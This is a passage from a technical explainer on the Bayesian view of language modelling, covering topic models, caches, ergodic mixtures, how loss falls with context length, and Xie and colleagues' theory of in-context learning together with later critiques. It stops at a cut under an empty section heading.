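1. For each topic, draw a distribution over the vocabulary from a Dirichlet.
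2. For each document, draw its topic proportions from another Dirichlet.
3. For each word in the document, draw a topic according to those proportions, then draw the word from that topic's distribution.

A topic model fitted to Wikipedia articles found a weather topic, with frequent words such as "storm", "hurricane" and "winds", and a weaponry topic, with frequent words such as "ships", "fleet" and "guns". An article about a storm that sank a fleet might be 80% weather and 20% weaponry. If "storm" has probability 0.02 under the weather topic and 0.0005 under the weaponry topic, its probability at any position in the article is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0161.

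In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Blei and colleagues justify the design with de Finetti's theorem, assuming that the words of a document are exchangeable. They make the same argument about the order of documents in a collection. They also make the strong assumption that the mixture is built from a few topics. With 20 fixed topics, a document's word frequencies can vary in only 19 independent ways, compared with 9,999 for an unrestricted vocabulary of 10,000 words.

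### A cache as Bayesian inference

A model without topics can draw each document's word frequencies directly from a Dirichlet distribution. Let φ*_w* be the unknown frequency of word *w* in this document, *m_w* its frequency in text generally, and α a positive number that is larger if documents differ less from these general frequencies. The prior density is proportional to the product of φ*_w*^(α*m_w* − 1) over all words in the vocabulary.

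After *n* words in which *w* occurs *c(w)* times, the likelihood is the product of φ*_w*^*c(w)*. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet, with *c(w)* + α*m_w* in place of α*m_w*. The probability that the next word is *w* is the posterior average of φ*_w*:

$$P(w\mid\text{past})=\frac{c(w)+\alpha m_w}{n+\alpha}=\frac{n}{n+\alpha}\cdot\frac{c(w)}{n}+\frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}\,m_w.$$

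The right-hand side interpolates a cache with a base distribution, so engineers who added a cache were computing, at least approximately, a posterior predictive for the document's word frequencies. With two words in the vocabulary, the formula is the Beta-Bernoulli rule for coin tosses, and a Pólya urn that starts with α*m_w* balls for each word gives the same predictions.

If α = 500 and a word has a general frequency of 0.0005, four occurrences in the first 200 words raise its probability to 4.25/700, or about 0.006, twelve times its starting value. The cache's weight at that point is 200/700, or 0.29. It rises to 0.80 after 2,000 words, because by then the document's own counts are better evidence than the general frequencies.

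The prior behind a cache model treats words as unrelated, except that their frequencies must sum to 1. Seeing "band" makes "band" more likely to appear again and "drummer" slightly less likely. Under latent Dirichlet allocation, "band" is evidence for a music topic, which makes "drummer" more likely too. A cache and a topic model apply the same rule of inference to different priors. Trigger pairs capture some of the same connections between words without a latent variable.

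MacKay and Peto (1995) used the Dirichlet rule to reinterpret smoothing, which they said often relied on a "kludge". They gave the word frequencies after each context a Dirichlet prior centred on a shared distribution. The rule then combines this distribution with counts of the words that followed the context anywhere in the training text, giving the shared distribution more weight when those counts are low. Adding a cache to an n-gram model uses the same calculation with counts from the current document.

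Practical caches depart from the exact rule in two ways. They usually add the counts to an n-gram prediction that changes at every position, while the derivation uses a fixed base distribution *m*. They also weight the cache differently. Kuhn kept the cache's weight constant once it held five words, although he considered letting it grow. Goodman allowed each component's weight to rise with the length of the document. If the n-gram's weight is constant and the cache's is proportional to *n*, Goodman's scheme gives the cache exactly the weight in the rule, *n*/(*n* + α), but the tuning procedure nearly always chose weights that hardly changed.

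A document's word frequencies may drift, making old counts less relevant. Clarkson and Robinson built this into their cache model by making a word's influence decay exponentially with distance. The decay treats word frequencies as changing over the course of the document. If they were fixed, the words would form an exchangeable sequence, and each occurrence would count equally regardless of its position.

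### Neural versions

Recurrent neural networks replaced n-grams in the early 2010s. They read text one word at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. In principle, the hidden state can retain information from any earlier point in the text, but in practice it often lost information from far back, so researchers added topic components again. In 2012 Tomas Mikolov and Geoffrey Zweig gave a recurrent network a summary of the topics in the preceding text as an additional input.

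That summary came from a separately fitted topic model. *TopicRNN* (Dieng, Gao and Wang, 2016) trained the topic model and the recurrent network together. The network handles grammar and other local patterns, while a latent vector of the document's topic proportions raises or lowers the scores of words, except common function words such as "the". TopicRNN predicted words better than earlier recurrent networks with added context features, and its topics were interpretable enough to offer an alternative to latent Dirichlet allocation.

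*Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) revived the cache. Its method stores recent hidden states, each with the word that followed it. To predict the next word, it compares the current hidden state with the stored ones and gives more probability to words that appeared earlier in similar contexts. It then interpolates this distribution with the network's own, as Kuhn did with the n-gram. The cache needs no training, so engineers can add it to a network that is already trained.

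On the Penn Treebank, a standard test set of *Wall Street Journal* text, the neural cache model reached a perplexity of 72.1 with 500 stored states. Mikolov and Zweig's combination of a recurrent network, topic features, a 5-gram and an ordinary cache had reached 90.3. The underlying networks also differed, so the 20% difference does not isolate the effect of the new cache. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) extended the store to millions of states and significantly improved existing models on kinds of text unlike their training data.

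### Why the separate component disappeared

*Recurrent Hierarchical Topic-Guided RNN for Language Generation* (2019) still argued that recurrent networks and transformers could miss a document's overall meaning, and that giving them longer contexts rarely solved the problem. Its solution was again to attach a topic model to a recurrent network. Large language models no longer use separate topic models, probably because of how the transformer is structured.

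A topic vector is computed from the text so far, so it adds no information to that text. It helped n-gram models because they use only the last few words, and it helped recurrent networks because they have to compress all the earlier text into a hidden state of fixed size. In a transformer, attention gives each position direct access to every earlier token in the context window, so the model can learn from the training loss how to combine evidence about the topic, including patterns that no one specified in advance. Some attention components, called induction heads, learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, much as a neural cache does.

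A hand-built topic model can still help when data or computing power is scarce, because it supplies an assumption that the network would otherwise have to learn. That advantage shrinks as the training text grows, as it did for Goodman's cache. *Deep de Finetti* provides direct evidence that transformers retain topical information without a built-in topic variable. It recovered estimates of documents' topic proportions from the activations of GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT.

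## Training text as a mixture of sources, and how loss falls with context

De Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to ordinary sentences because their word order matters. A more general theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann, requires only that the statistics of the text not depend on where one starts reading.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

A process that generates text is stationary if every string of tokens is as likely to occur at one position as at any other. Every infinite exchangeable sequence is stationary, but some stationary sequences are not exchangeable. For example, a process that alternates between *a* and *b*, starting with either at random, produces *abab* with probability 1/2 at every position but never produces *aabb*, which contains the same letters in a different order.

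Informally, a process is ergodic if one sufficiently long sample is enough to estimate its statistics (Crutchfield, 2025, *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*). The alternating process is ergodic, and so is a coin with a fixed bias. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a very simple example of a non-ergodic process. With probability 1/2 the process produces only zeros, and otherwise it produces only ones. Averaged over many samples, half the digits are ones, but no single sample, however long, contains both digits. A coin whose bias is drawn afresh for each sequence, the main example in *Signatures of Infinity* (Crutchfield and Marzen, 2015), is non-ergodic for the same reason. A long run of tosses reveals that coin's bias but not how the bias varies between sequences.

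Web text also looks non-ergodic. Even a very long cookery book would give us accurate word frequencies only for cookery, not for the whole web.

### A label that stays fixed

Von Neumann showed that every stationary process is a mixture of stationary ergodic processes, called its ergodic components. Shalizi and Kontorovich describe the mixture as picking one component at random, then generating the entire sample from it. A document with a hidden source is generated the same way, and the component's label is a latent variable that is fixed for the whole document. De Finetti's theorem is the special case in which each component produces independent draws.

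The label can't change partway through an infinite sample because it depends only on the long-run frequency of each finite string in the sample, such as "the" or "of the". Deleting the first token changes none of these frequencies, so they are the same wherever we start. The lecture notes *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* put two samples in the same component if all these frequencies match. The notes also prove that if there are countably many components, some procedure that reads longer and longer prefixes will settle on the right one with probability 1.

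Knowing the component is not always enough to predict the next token. The alternating process, for example, has only one component, but each letter depends entirely on the letter before it.

Real documents are finite and not quite stationary. Genzel and Charniak found in 2002 that the uncertainty about a word, given only the few words before it, rises over the course of a document, whereas in stationary text it would stay the same. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) replicated this finding. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) describes training sequences as pieces of a long concatenation of documents. This hides some of the nonstationarity, because a piece can begin anywhere in a document, but it also means that some pieces span two documents and have two sources.

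### Loss at each position

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, look at the loss at each position separately. If a predictor matches the training distribution, its expected loss at position ℓ is the entropy of that token given the earlier ones, $h_\ell=H(X_\ell\mid X_1,\dots,X_{\ell-1})$. For stationary data, this quantity can't rise with position:

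$$h_{\ell+1}=H(X_{\ell+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_\ell)\;\le\;H(X_{\ell+1}\mid X_2,\dots,X_\ell)=h_\ell.$$

The inequality holds because ignoring the first token can't improve predictions on average. The last equality follows from stationarity, which makes predicting a token from the ℓ − 1 tokens before it equally hard at every position. Riechers and colleagues call any such fall in loss "in-context learning", using the term more broadly than for improvement from examples in a prompt.

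How loss falls with context depends on the data. The paper's small transformers, trained on artificial processes, converged to the calculated loss at each position. For a biased coin, the loss is flat. For a process that never produces two 1s in a row, the loss drops after the first token and then stays level. For a process that always produces 1s in runs of even length, the loss falls exponentially. Each of these processes has a single ergodic component, so a fall in loss with context is not, by itself, evidence that a model is inferring a document-level latent.

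We can separate out the part that does come from the latent. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, splits the entropy in two:

$$H(X_\ell\mid\text{past})=H(X_\ell\mid\text{past},D)+I(X_\ell;D\mid\text{past}).$$

The first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that knows the source *D*. The second is the information that the next token carries about *D*, which is also the extra loss from not knowing *D*. Over a whole document, the extra loss adds up to at most the entropy of *D*, a bound that Crutchfield also derives. If there are 1,000 equally likely sources, not knowing which one produced the document adds at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to the total loss, however long the document is.

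The loss on one particular source is a different matter, because it depends on every other source in training. Let π*_c* be the prior probability of source *c*, and *Q_c* its distribution over text. For a past *w* of a given length and a next token *x*, the expected loss on text from source *c* is

$$-\sum_{w,x}Q_c(wx)\,\log\frac{\sum_{c'}\pi_{c'}\,Q_{c'}(wx)}{\sum_{c'}\pi_{c'}\,Q_{c'}(w)}.$$

Source *c* alone determines how often each text comes up, but the fraction is the posterior predictive, which averages over all the sources. In the two-author example, the first prediction for "whilst" was 0.0125, although the first author's rate is 0.02. Adding a third, equally likely author with a rate of 0.05 raises the first prediction to 0.025. This changes the expected loss on the first author's opening word, even though the first author's writing hasn't changed.

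### Mr. Dursley and Mr. Wonka

Riechers and colleagues built a toy corpus from two sources. Both produce filler words ("something", "blah") and occasionally "Mr." followed by a name. In one source the name is always Dursley, as in the Harry Potter books, and in the other it is always Wonka, as in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Each sequence comes from one source, and the two sources are equally likely.

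The filler gives no clue to the source, so the best prediction at the first "Mr." is 50% for each name, which gives a loss of one bit. After that, the name is certain. All the extra loss from not knowing the source therefore occurs on a single token, and it equals the entropy of the source label.

A transformer can learn to repeat sequences from earlier in a text with an induction head, which in the standard account works in two steps. An attention component in one layer records at each position which token came just before. A component in a later layer attends to positions whose recorded token matches the current one, and raises the probability of the token at those positions. If "Mr. Wonka" appears early in a document, the circuit raises the probability of "Wonka" after the next "Mr."

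The paper's two-layer transformer predicted the name with low confidence at first and high confidence once it had appeared. Its training curves had the bump that earlier work had linked to the formation of induction heads. But the loss curves don't identify the mechanism, because a recurrent network, whose architecture can't implement induction heads, reached almost the same loss at every position and showed signs of a similar abrupt transition.

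This corpus also cannot show whether a model is copying a name or inferring the book. A reader who saw "chocolate" and "factory" on the first page would expect "Wonka" after the first "Mr.", before the name had appeared. The toy sources share all their filler, so the words before the first name give no clue to the source.

### A bag of coins

In a second experiment, each training sequence recorded the tosses of one coin, drawn at random from *N* coins with evenly spaced biases. With three coins, the probabilities of heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

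As *N* grows, the prior approaches the uniform one, and after *k* heads in ℓ tosses the best prediction for heads is the familiar (*k* + 1)/(ℓ + 2). Under this prior, every value of *k* from 0 to ℓ is equally likely. The expected loss is therefore the average entropy of these predictions:

$$h=\frac{1}{\ell+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\ell}B\!\left(\frac{k+1}{\ell+2}\right),\qquad B(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

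The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. With more tosses, the average approaches the area under the curve *B*, which is 1/2. The sum is close to (ℓ + 2)/2, so dividing it by ℓ + 1 gives an average about 1/(2ℓ) above 1/2. After 100 tosses, not knowing the coin adds about 0.005 nats per toss, and after 200 it adds about half that.

With only a few possible coins, the excess loss eventually falls exponentially, because a predictor soon has overwhelming evidence for one of them. The slower decline requires a continuum of possible sources. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby obtained the general law in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, and Crutchfield and Marzen later derived it as well. If the latent consists of *K* continuous quantities, the information the past carries about the future grows like (*K*/2) ln ℓ, so the excess loss at each position falls like *K*/(2ℓ).

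The loss on a fair coin, however, rises before it falls. In the many-coin limit, it is 0.693 nats before any toss, 0.752 after one and 0.765 after two, and then it starts to fall. The initial prediction of 1/2 is correct. After one toss, the prediction for the side that landed up becomes 2/3, which is overconfident for a fair coin. Averaged over all the coins, the loss does fall after the first toss, from 0.693 to 0.637, and the theorem about falling loss applies only to this average.

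Five-layer transformers closely matched both sets of calculated curves when a special token marked the start of each sequence. Without that token, they did not fit the curves even roughly at the first few positions.

### Language, genre, author, attitude

Riechers and colleagues propose that a reader of web text faces a hierarchy of ambiguities, from language through genre and author to attitude. How fast each ambiguity resolves depends on how the sources differ. If two sources use different vocabularies, as the Dursley and Wonka texts do, one token can identify the source. If they share a vocabulary but one never produces certain sequences, a predictor can rule that source out as soon as such a sequence appears. If both can produce every sequence and differ only in the probabilities, as two biased coins do, the posterior approaches certainty but never reaches it.

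Some hidden causes can take much longer to infer than others. A word or two is usually enough to tell French from English. In text by the first author of the two-author example, each word provides 0.0185 bits of evidence on average, so it takes about 360 words to reach odds of 100 to 1. Real authors differ in far more than one word, but an ironic attitude may take just as long to detect.

The paper tested names and coins, not the hierarchy itself, and real text doesn't have to follow the hierarchy's order. For example, a byline can identify the author before the genre is clear, and some authors write in two languages. It is also unclear what the components of real text would be. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) raises the question of whether a model should cover one register of one language or any register of any language.

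### How loss falls on real text

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss of four models with between one and eight billion parameters. The loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context on web text, but seemed to level off on poetry. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the excess loss falls roughly as a power of the context length, with exponents of about 0.33 for simple children's stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles. Doubling the context therefore removes about 20% of the excess for the stories and 17% for Wikipedia, compared with half for the coins. Adding more coin-like parameters would not explain this slower decline, because their excess loss, *K*/(2ℓ), also halves when ℓ doubles.

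A latent variable with unlimited detail might explain how loss falls with context. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) models a text as describing an endless list of facts, which are fixed within one text but vary between texts. De Giuli instead gives each document its own grammar, in which each rule is either on or off, and this is hidden until the rule is first used. The extra loss at a position is proportional to the rate at which new rules are still appearing. This prediction fits the curves from Scheibner and colleagues well over a wide range of lengths, but for two of the models the measured loss keeps falling where the theory predicts it will level off.

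The fits also depend on the loss that would remain with unlimited context, which nobody has observed. De Giuli estimates 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character for web text. Scheibner and colleagues argue that if a document-wide latent explains the decline, knowing that latent must leave less than half a bit of uncertainty per character, or a handful of bits per word. Knowing an author or topic that only set word frequencies would leave far more uncertainty.

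Riechers and colleagues point out that nested grammatical structure can produce a power law even in a single ergodic source, so hidden sources aren't the only possible explanation. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) reports that models need only nearby text to predict most tokens correctly and confidently, so the benefit of long contexts must come from a minority of tokens.

### Inputs unlike the training data

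The argument assumes that test sequences come from the same mixture as the training data. Training loss does not constrain the model's predictions after prefixes that never occur in training, so Riechers and colleagues can say only that the average loss on new data will be at least the entropy of that data.

Suppose we give a network trained on the Dursley and Wonka corpus a text about "Mr. Bucket". Both sources assign this text probability zero, so Bayes' rule would divide by zero and gives no posterior. An induction head might still copy "Bucket" after the next "Mr.", if the network has a token for the name. A recurrent network with the same training loss might do something else because its mechanism is different. Riechers and colleagues expect induction heads to generalise to some unfamiliar patterns of this kind, but they did not test this.

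## The theory that prompts work by revealing a shared concept

A prompt can be unlike anything in a model's training data. For example, it might consist of the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives its highest probability to "Polish" as the continuation. The last line alone could just as well continue with "a physicist", so the model must be using the first two lines to work out the task.

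Language models can perform a task better when the prompt includes examples, each an input paired with an output, even though the examples don't change the model's weights. This is called in-context learning. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-3 to do this. Xie and colleagues trace the ability to ordinary documents. A collection of short biographies, for example, tends to keep the same pattern throughout, such as name, nationality, occupation. A model has to infer that pattern to predict the document well, and it can then infer the pattern in a prompt's examples the same way.

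### A prompt as an improbable document

In the theory, each training document has a concept θ, which sets the transition table of the hidden Markov model that generates the document. In the biographies, the concept would make a nationality usually follow a name, and an occupation usually follow a nationality.

A prompt contains *n* examples of *k* tokens each. The first *k* − 1 tokens of an example are the input and the last is the output. A delimiter, such as a line break, follows each example, and the prompt ends with a test input whose output the model must predict. All the examples share one concept, θ\*. Each example starts in a newly drawn hidden state and then follows the same transition table as a training document with that concept.

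This prompt is a very strange document under the training distribution, because a biography would normally move from "German" to an occupation, not to "Mahatma Gandhi". Theorems about Bayesian posteriors converging on the truth typically assume that observations are independent or drawn from the model itself. Prompts satisfy neither condition, since the training distribution treats successive examples as connected parts of one text. Xie and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that a predictor matching the training distribution exactly would still settle on θ\*.

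### The five assumptions

1. Certain hidden states always produce the delimiter, and no other states do. A delimiter therefore narrows down the hidden state, though it may not identify it.
2. No delimiter is much more likely under a wrong concept than under the right one. Otherwise the line breaks themselves could count as strong evidence for the wrong concept.
3. Examples start in roughly the way that text normally continues after a delimiter. The permitted difference depends on how clear the answer is. If the best answer has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.2, the gap is 0.4, and the two distributions over starting states may differ by at most a quarter of that, or 0.1, in the probability of any event.
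4. The prompt's concept is one of the concepts in the training distribution.
5. Under the prompt's concept, any hidden state can start a document or follow any other state, and some state can produce each token. The prior also covers every concept. Together these conditions ensure that the prompt is improbable but not impossible.

The fourth assumption is the most restrictive because it limits the theorem to cases where the model recognises a task already in the training data. A model might still learn a new task from examples, but this theory would not explain how.

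### How the examples single out a concept

In the mixture equation, the weight of a rival concept θ relative to the right one is

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\theta^*\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,\exp\big(n\cdot r_n(\theta)\big),\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}.$$

*r_n* is the average evidence per example in favour of the rival. For θ\*, it is zero, so the exponential factor is always 1. If *r_n* approaches a negative number for every other concept, the factors for those concepts shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, and only θ\* still affects the prediction.

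Suppose a nationality follows a name with probability 0.6 under the right concept and 0.1 under the wrong one. Each example then multiplies the odds on the right concept by 6. The jump from "German" to a new name is improbable, but it doesn't affect the odds if it is equally improbable under both concepts. If the jump is four times as likely under the wrong concept, each example multiplies the odds by only 6/4, or 1.5, and ten examples still raise even odds to about 58 to 1. If it is eight times as likely, the factor is 0.75, and every further example makes the wrong concept more probable.

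The general proof makes the same comparison. Under the training distribution, each example depends on earlier ones only through the hidden state at the delimiter before it. The first two assumptions restrict this state enough that treating the examples as independent causes only a bounded error per example. Xie and colleagues show that *r_n* has a negative limit if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\varepsilon_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

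They call this condition distinguishability. KL*ⱼ* is the average divergence between the prompt's distribution for the *j*-th token of an example and the rival's prediction for that token. The left-hand side is therefore the evidence against the rival within one example. The right-hand side contains the largest errors that the unusual starts and the delimiters can introduce. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they add terms only to the left-hand side. The evidence can come from the inputs as well as the outputs, which matters for later experiments with random labels.

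Theorem 1 states that if the condition holds for every rival concept, with enough examples the predictor's most probable output becomes the best possible answer, and its error rate reaches the minimum for the task. The theorem covers only the most probable output, because the third assumption allows the probabilities to remain slightly wrong. It also describes a limit and does not give the number of examples needed.

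The condition can be hard to meet. The starting error is log(1/*c*), where *c* is a lower bound on the probability that a document with the right concept starts in any given hidden state. With 100 hidden states, *c* is at most 0.01, so the starting error is at least 4.6 nats. Even if the delimiters add no error, each example must provide more than 4.6 nats of evidence against every rival concept. But the proof uses worst-case bounds, so weaker examples may be enough in practice.

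### Concepts that are hard to tell apart

Some concepts will fail this test. For example, if the concept can vary continuously, there are always rivals arbitrarily close to θ\*, and no fixed amount of evidence per example rules them all out. Such rivals make predictions similar to those of θ\*, so relying on them causes limited error.

Theorem 2 makes this precise by assuming that predictions change smoothly with the concept. If a rival concept fails the condition, its total divergence over the example's *k* tokens is at most ε_start + ε_delim. Smoothness limits how much of this total can fall on the output token, so the divergence there is at most proportional to 1/(*k* − 1). Theorem 3 gives a similar guarantee without smoothness if the test input has a random length.

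Xie and colleagues describe the resulting excess error as falling roughly as 1/*k*. Their own formula implies a slower decline. It converts a divergence into an error rate δ by inverting

$$g(\delta)=\tfrac12\big[(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)+(1+\delta)\log(1+\delta)\big],$$

which is close to δ²/2 when δ is small. The guaranteed excess error is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, and falls as 1/√*k*. Examples must be about four times as long to halve it.

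### Experiments on a synthetic corpus

To test these ideas, Xie and colleagues built GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset), a corpus with five equally likely concepts. It has 1,000 training documents of 10,240 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens.

Each hidden state in GINC combines one of ten entities, which stand for people such as Einstein, with one of ten properties, such as nationality. A fixed 10-by-10 table gives the token for each combination. The entity stays the same from one token to the next with probability at least 0.9, while the property usually changes. The concept is the transition table for properties, so it determines whether, say, a nationality or an occupation tends to follow a name.

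The prompts contained up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each. The correct output was always the most probable one under the prompt's concept, so a perfect predictor could reach 100%. Both transformers and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, were more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. The table gives accuracy with 64 examples of 10 tokens, and the loss on held-out documents in brackets.

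| Model | 50-token vocabulary | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% (1.50) | 67.4% (1.59) | 92.8% (1.45) |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% (1.33) | 84.6% (1.42) | 98.4% (1.28) |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% (1.33) | 88.7% (1.43) | 98.1% (1.28) |
| LSTM | 95.8% (1.35) | 95.8% (1.44) | 99.2% (1.31) |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier even though there are more possible answers. Fewer hidden states share a token, so each token reveals more about the current state, which a model has to infer as well as the concept.

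Three further experiments removed parts of the setup. A transformer trained on documents with a single concept did not improve with more examples, which is unsurprising because its training never required it to infer a document's concept. Training on random data that contained every possible token transition did not produce in-context learning, so variety alone is not enough. A model trained on the usual five concepts failed on prompts from five new ones. An exact Bayesian predictor would have the same difficulty, because the new concepts are not in its prior.

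In-context learning on GINC was also sensitive to the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each. Accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same examples, much as it does for GPT-3. An exact predictor for GINC could also give different answers for different orders, because the jump from one example to the next depends on which two examples are adjacent. But the experiment used the four-layer transformer, the weakest model in the table, and did not compare it with the exact predictor, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from poor training.

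In another version of the corpus, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, the model was less accurate with one or a few examples than with none, but its accuracy recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar format initially distracts the model. This loosely fits the theory, since a few examples may not provide enough evidence to outweigh the unusual transitions between them.

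Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues repeated the GINC experiments in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) and found that the original setup had not trained the smaller models for long enough. When they gave every model the same amount of computation, the four-layer transformer's loss fell to 1.333, almost equal to the 1.330 of models with 8, 12 and 16 layers.

They also compared the learning curves with a formula derived from Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, a task has prior probability ρ and gives its own outputs probability *P*, while the alternatives give them probability *Q*. After *n* examples, the probability of the right output is

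$$\frac{\rho P^{\,n+1}+(1-\rho)Q^{\,n+1}}{\rho P^{\,n}+(1-\rho)Q^{\,n}}.$$

With ρ = 0.2, *P* = 0.8 and *Q* = 0.2, this gives 0.32 with no examples, then 0.50, 0.68 and 0.76 after one, two and three. The fitted version adds a parameter for how much a model learns from each example. This parameter was generally higher for longer examples, as the theory predicts. The fitted priors were roughly uniform, like the real ones.

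When Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian formula to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest better than three non-Bayesian alternatives. Its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative, a power law. But all four formulas fitted the complete curves about equally well, with errors between 0.027 and 0.028, so the shape of a curve is weak evidence that a model is Bayesian.

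A learning curve also does not show whether a network represents the concept internally. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on GINC can form a task vector, a list of internal numbers that stands for the task. However, the training included an extra objective designed to encourage this, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training.

### Nearly equal loss, different behaviour

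Theorem 1 applies to a trained network only to the extent that the network matches the training distribution. Prompts are so rare under that distribution that a model could be badly wrong about them with almost no increase in its loss.

About a tenth of the tokens in GINC are delimiters. If they occurred independently, the probability that a passage had a delimiter in all 64 places where a long prompt needs one would be 10⁻⁶⁴. A corpus of 10 million tokens would almost certainly not contain such a passage.

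Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, turned this observation into a formal objection within Xie's own setting. They start with an exact copy of the training distribution that answers prompts correctly. They then change its predictions only at the end of texts in the form of a prompt with *n* examples, making the second most likely continuation slightly more likely than the first. This adds at most about one bit to the expected loss on such a text. Averaged over all texts, the extra loss is at most about one bit multiplied by the probability of a text in prompt form, which falls exponentially with *n*. So for any tolerance, however small, a model can be within that tolerance of the ideal loss and still give the wrong answer if the prompt is long enough.

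The proof treats the prompt's concept as having zero prior probability. This is true of a single point in a continuous range but not of one of GINC's five concepts, though the gap is easy to close. By the fifth assumption, there is always some chance of moving to a non-delimiter state, even under the right concept, so prompts become exponentially rare under that concept too.

The altered model is a mathematical construction, and ordinary training might never produce anything like it. To see how much behaviour can vary in trained networks, Reizinger and colleagues trained three transformers on strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. One had only this ordinary training. The other two were also trained on disordered strings, one with unbalanced completions and the other with balanced ones. All three were then given beginnings that break the order, such as *abaa*.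 The completed strings had equal numbers of each letter 44% of the time for the ordinary model, 0% for the model trained on unbalanced completions and 83% for the one trained on balanced completions. Yet their losses on normal strings were close, at 0.0215, 0.0223 and 0.0199 respectively. Few-shot prompts are a less extreme case, because they have a small positive probability under Xie's assumptions, whereas these beginnings never occur in normal strings.

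Results from GINC support the objection under ordinary training. With the 50-token vocabulary, the LSTM has a slightly higher loss than the 12-layer transformer but answers 96% of prompts correctly, compared with 81% for the transformer. Xie and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the 12- and 16-layer transformers, which have the same loss and score 81% and 85%. That difference is less convincing because the margins of error are 7 and 3 points. Arora and colleagues found that models needed at least three layers to learn from examples on GINC, even though models with two and three layers had similar losses (1.348 and 1.341). *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) had already reported that larger language models can do better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

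So something besides the loss must explain why trained networks answer prompts as well as they do. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this performance to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't specify which biases are responsible or whether they favour Bayesian behaviour in particular.

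*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) provides some evidence that they can. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial sources simple enough to calculate the exact Bayesian predictor for. In one source, each token stood for a pair of values that followed independent chains. The researchers then tested a trained model on sequences with the 64 token labels shuffled, so that the values the model had learned to read from the labels were no longer independent.

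A Bayesian predictor whose prior includes only independent chains can't learn the new pattern, however long the sequence. On the harder version of the test, Feder and Urbanke calculated that its loss would stay about 2.24 bits per token above that of a predictor that knew the source. After 1,024 tokens, the measured excess was 2.30 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.31 for the transformer. The transformer therefore matched the Bayesian predictor even when that predictor was badly wrong, on sequences that are extremely improbable under the training distribution. This doesn't refute Reizinger and colleagues, who argue about what low loss guarantees. Feder and Urbanke also note that good average loss does not establish Bayesian behaviour, and their tests used continuous sequences, not lists of separate examples.

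### From hidden Markov models to natural text

The most important consequence of Xie's theorem for natural text is that a model can learn in context without training on prompts. For an ideal predictor, at least, learning to predict documents that each keep to one concept can be enough. Before this result, it was hard to see why a model trained on ordinary prose could use a list of examples.

Whether large models work this way depends on several of the theorem's assumptions. A hidden Markov model with a fixed number of states cannot track arbitrarily deep grammatical nesting, so it is at best a crude model of prose. Real documents may also combine material from several sources. The fourth assumption is hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts in a web-scale corpus. If a model succeeds at an apparently new task, the task may have been in the training data in another form, or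 the model may have done something beyond choosing among known concepts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some unseen concepts by combining familiar content with general operations such as copying and reordering, but their theorem doesn't cover this. As Zhao puts it, in-context learning inherits the assumptions of the pretraining mixture, so it can be efficient on familiar kinds of task and fragile elsewhere.

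Xie and colleagues tested one prediction on GPT-3 using LAMBADA, a benchmark where the model has to complete a passage. The test passages were 200 to 300 characters long. With five examples of similar length, GPT-3 was right 69.8% of the time. With five examples of 500 to 600 characters, accuracy rose to 70.7%, even though these were less like the test passages in length. Repeating the five short examples to make the prompt longer gave 69.6%, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the gain. Ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The theory predicts this pattern if longer examples contain more evidence about the shared concept. But the paper gives no margins of error, and a gain of 0.9 points on one benchmark could easily have another cause.

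## Choosing a known task or learning a new one

Xie and colleagues proved their theorem for prompts whose concept already occurs in the training data. But a user can ask a model to sort film reviews into "foo" and "bar", a task that probably appears in no document. If the model succeeds, either it can do more than select a known concept, or its known concepts cover much more than the tasks it has seen.

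### Recognition and learning

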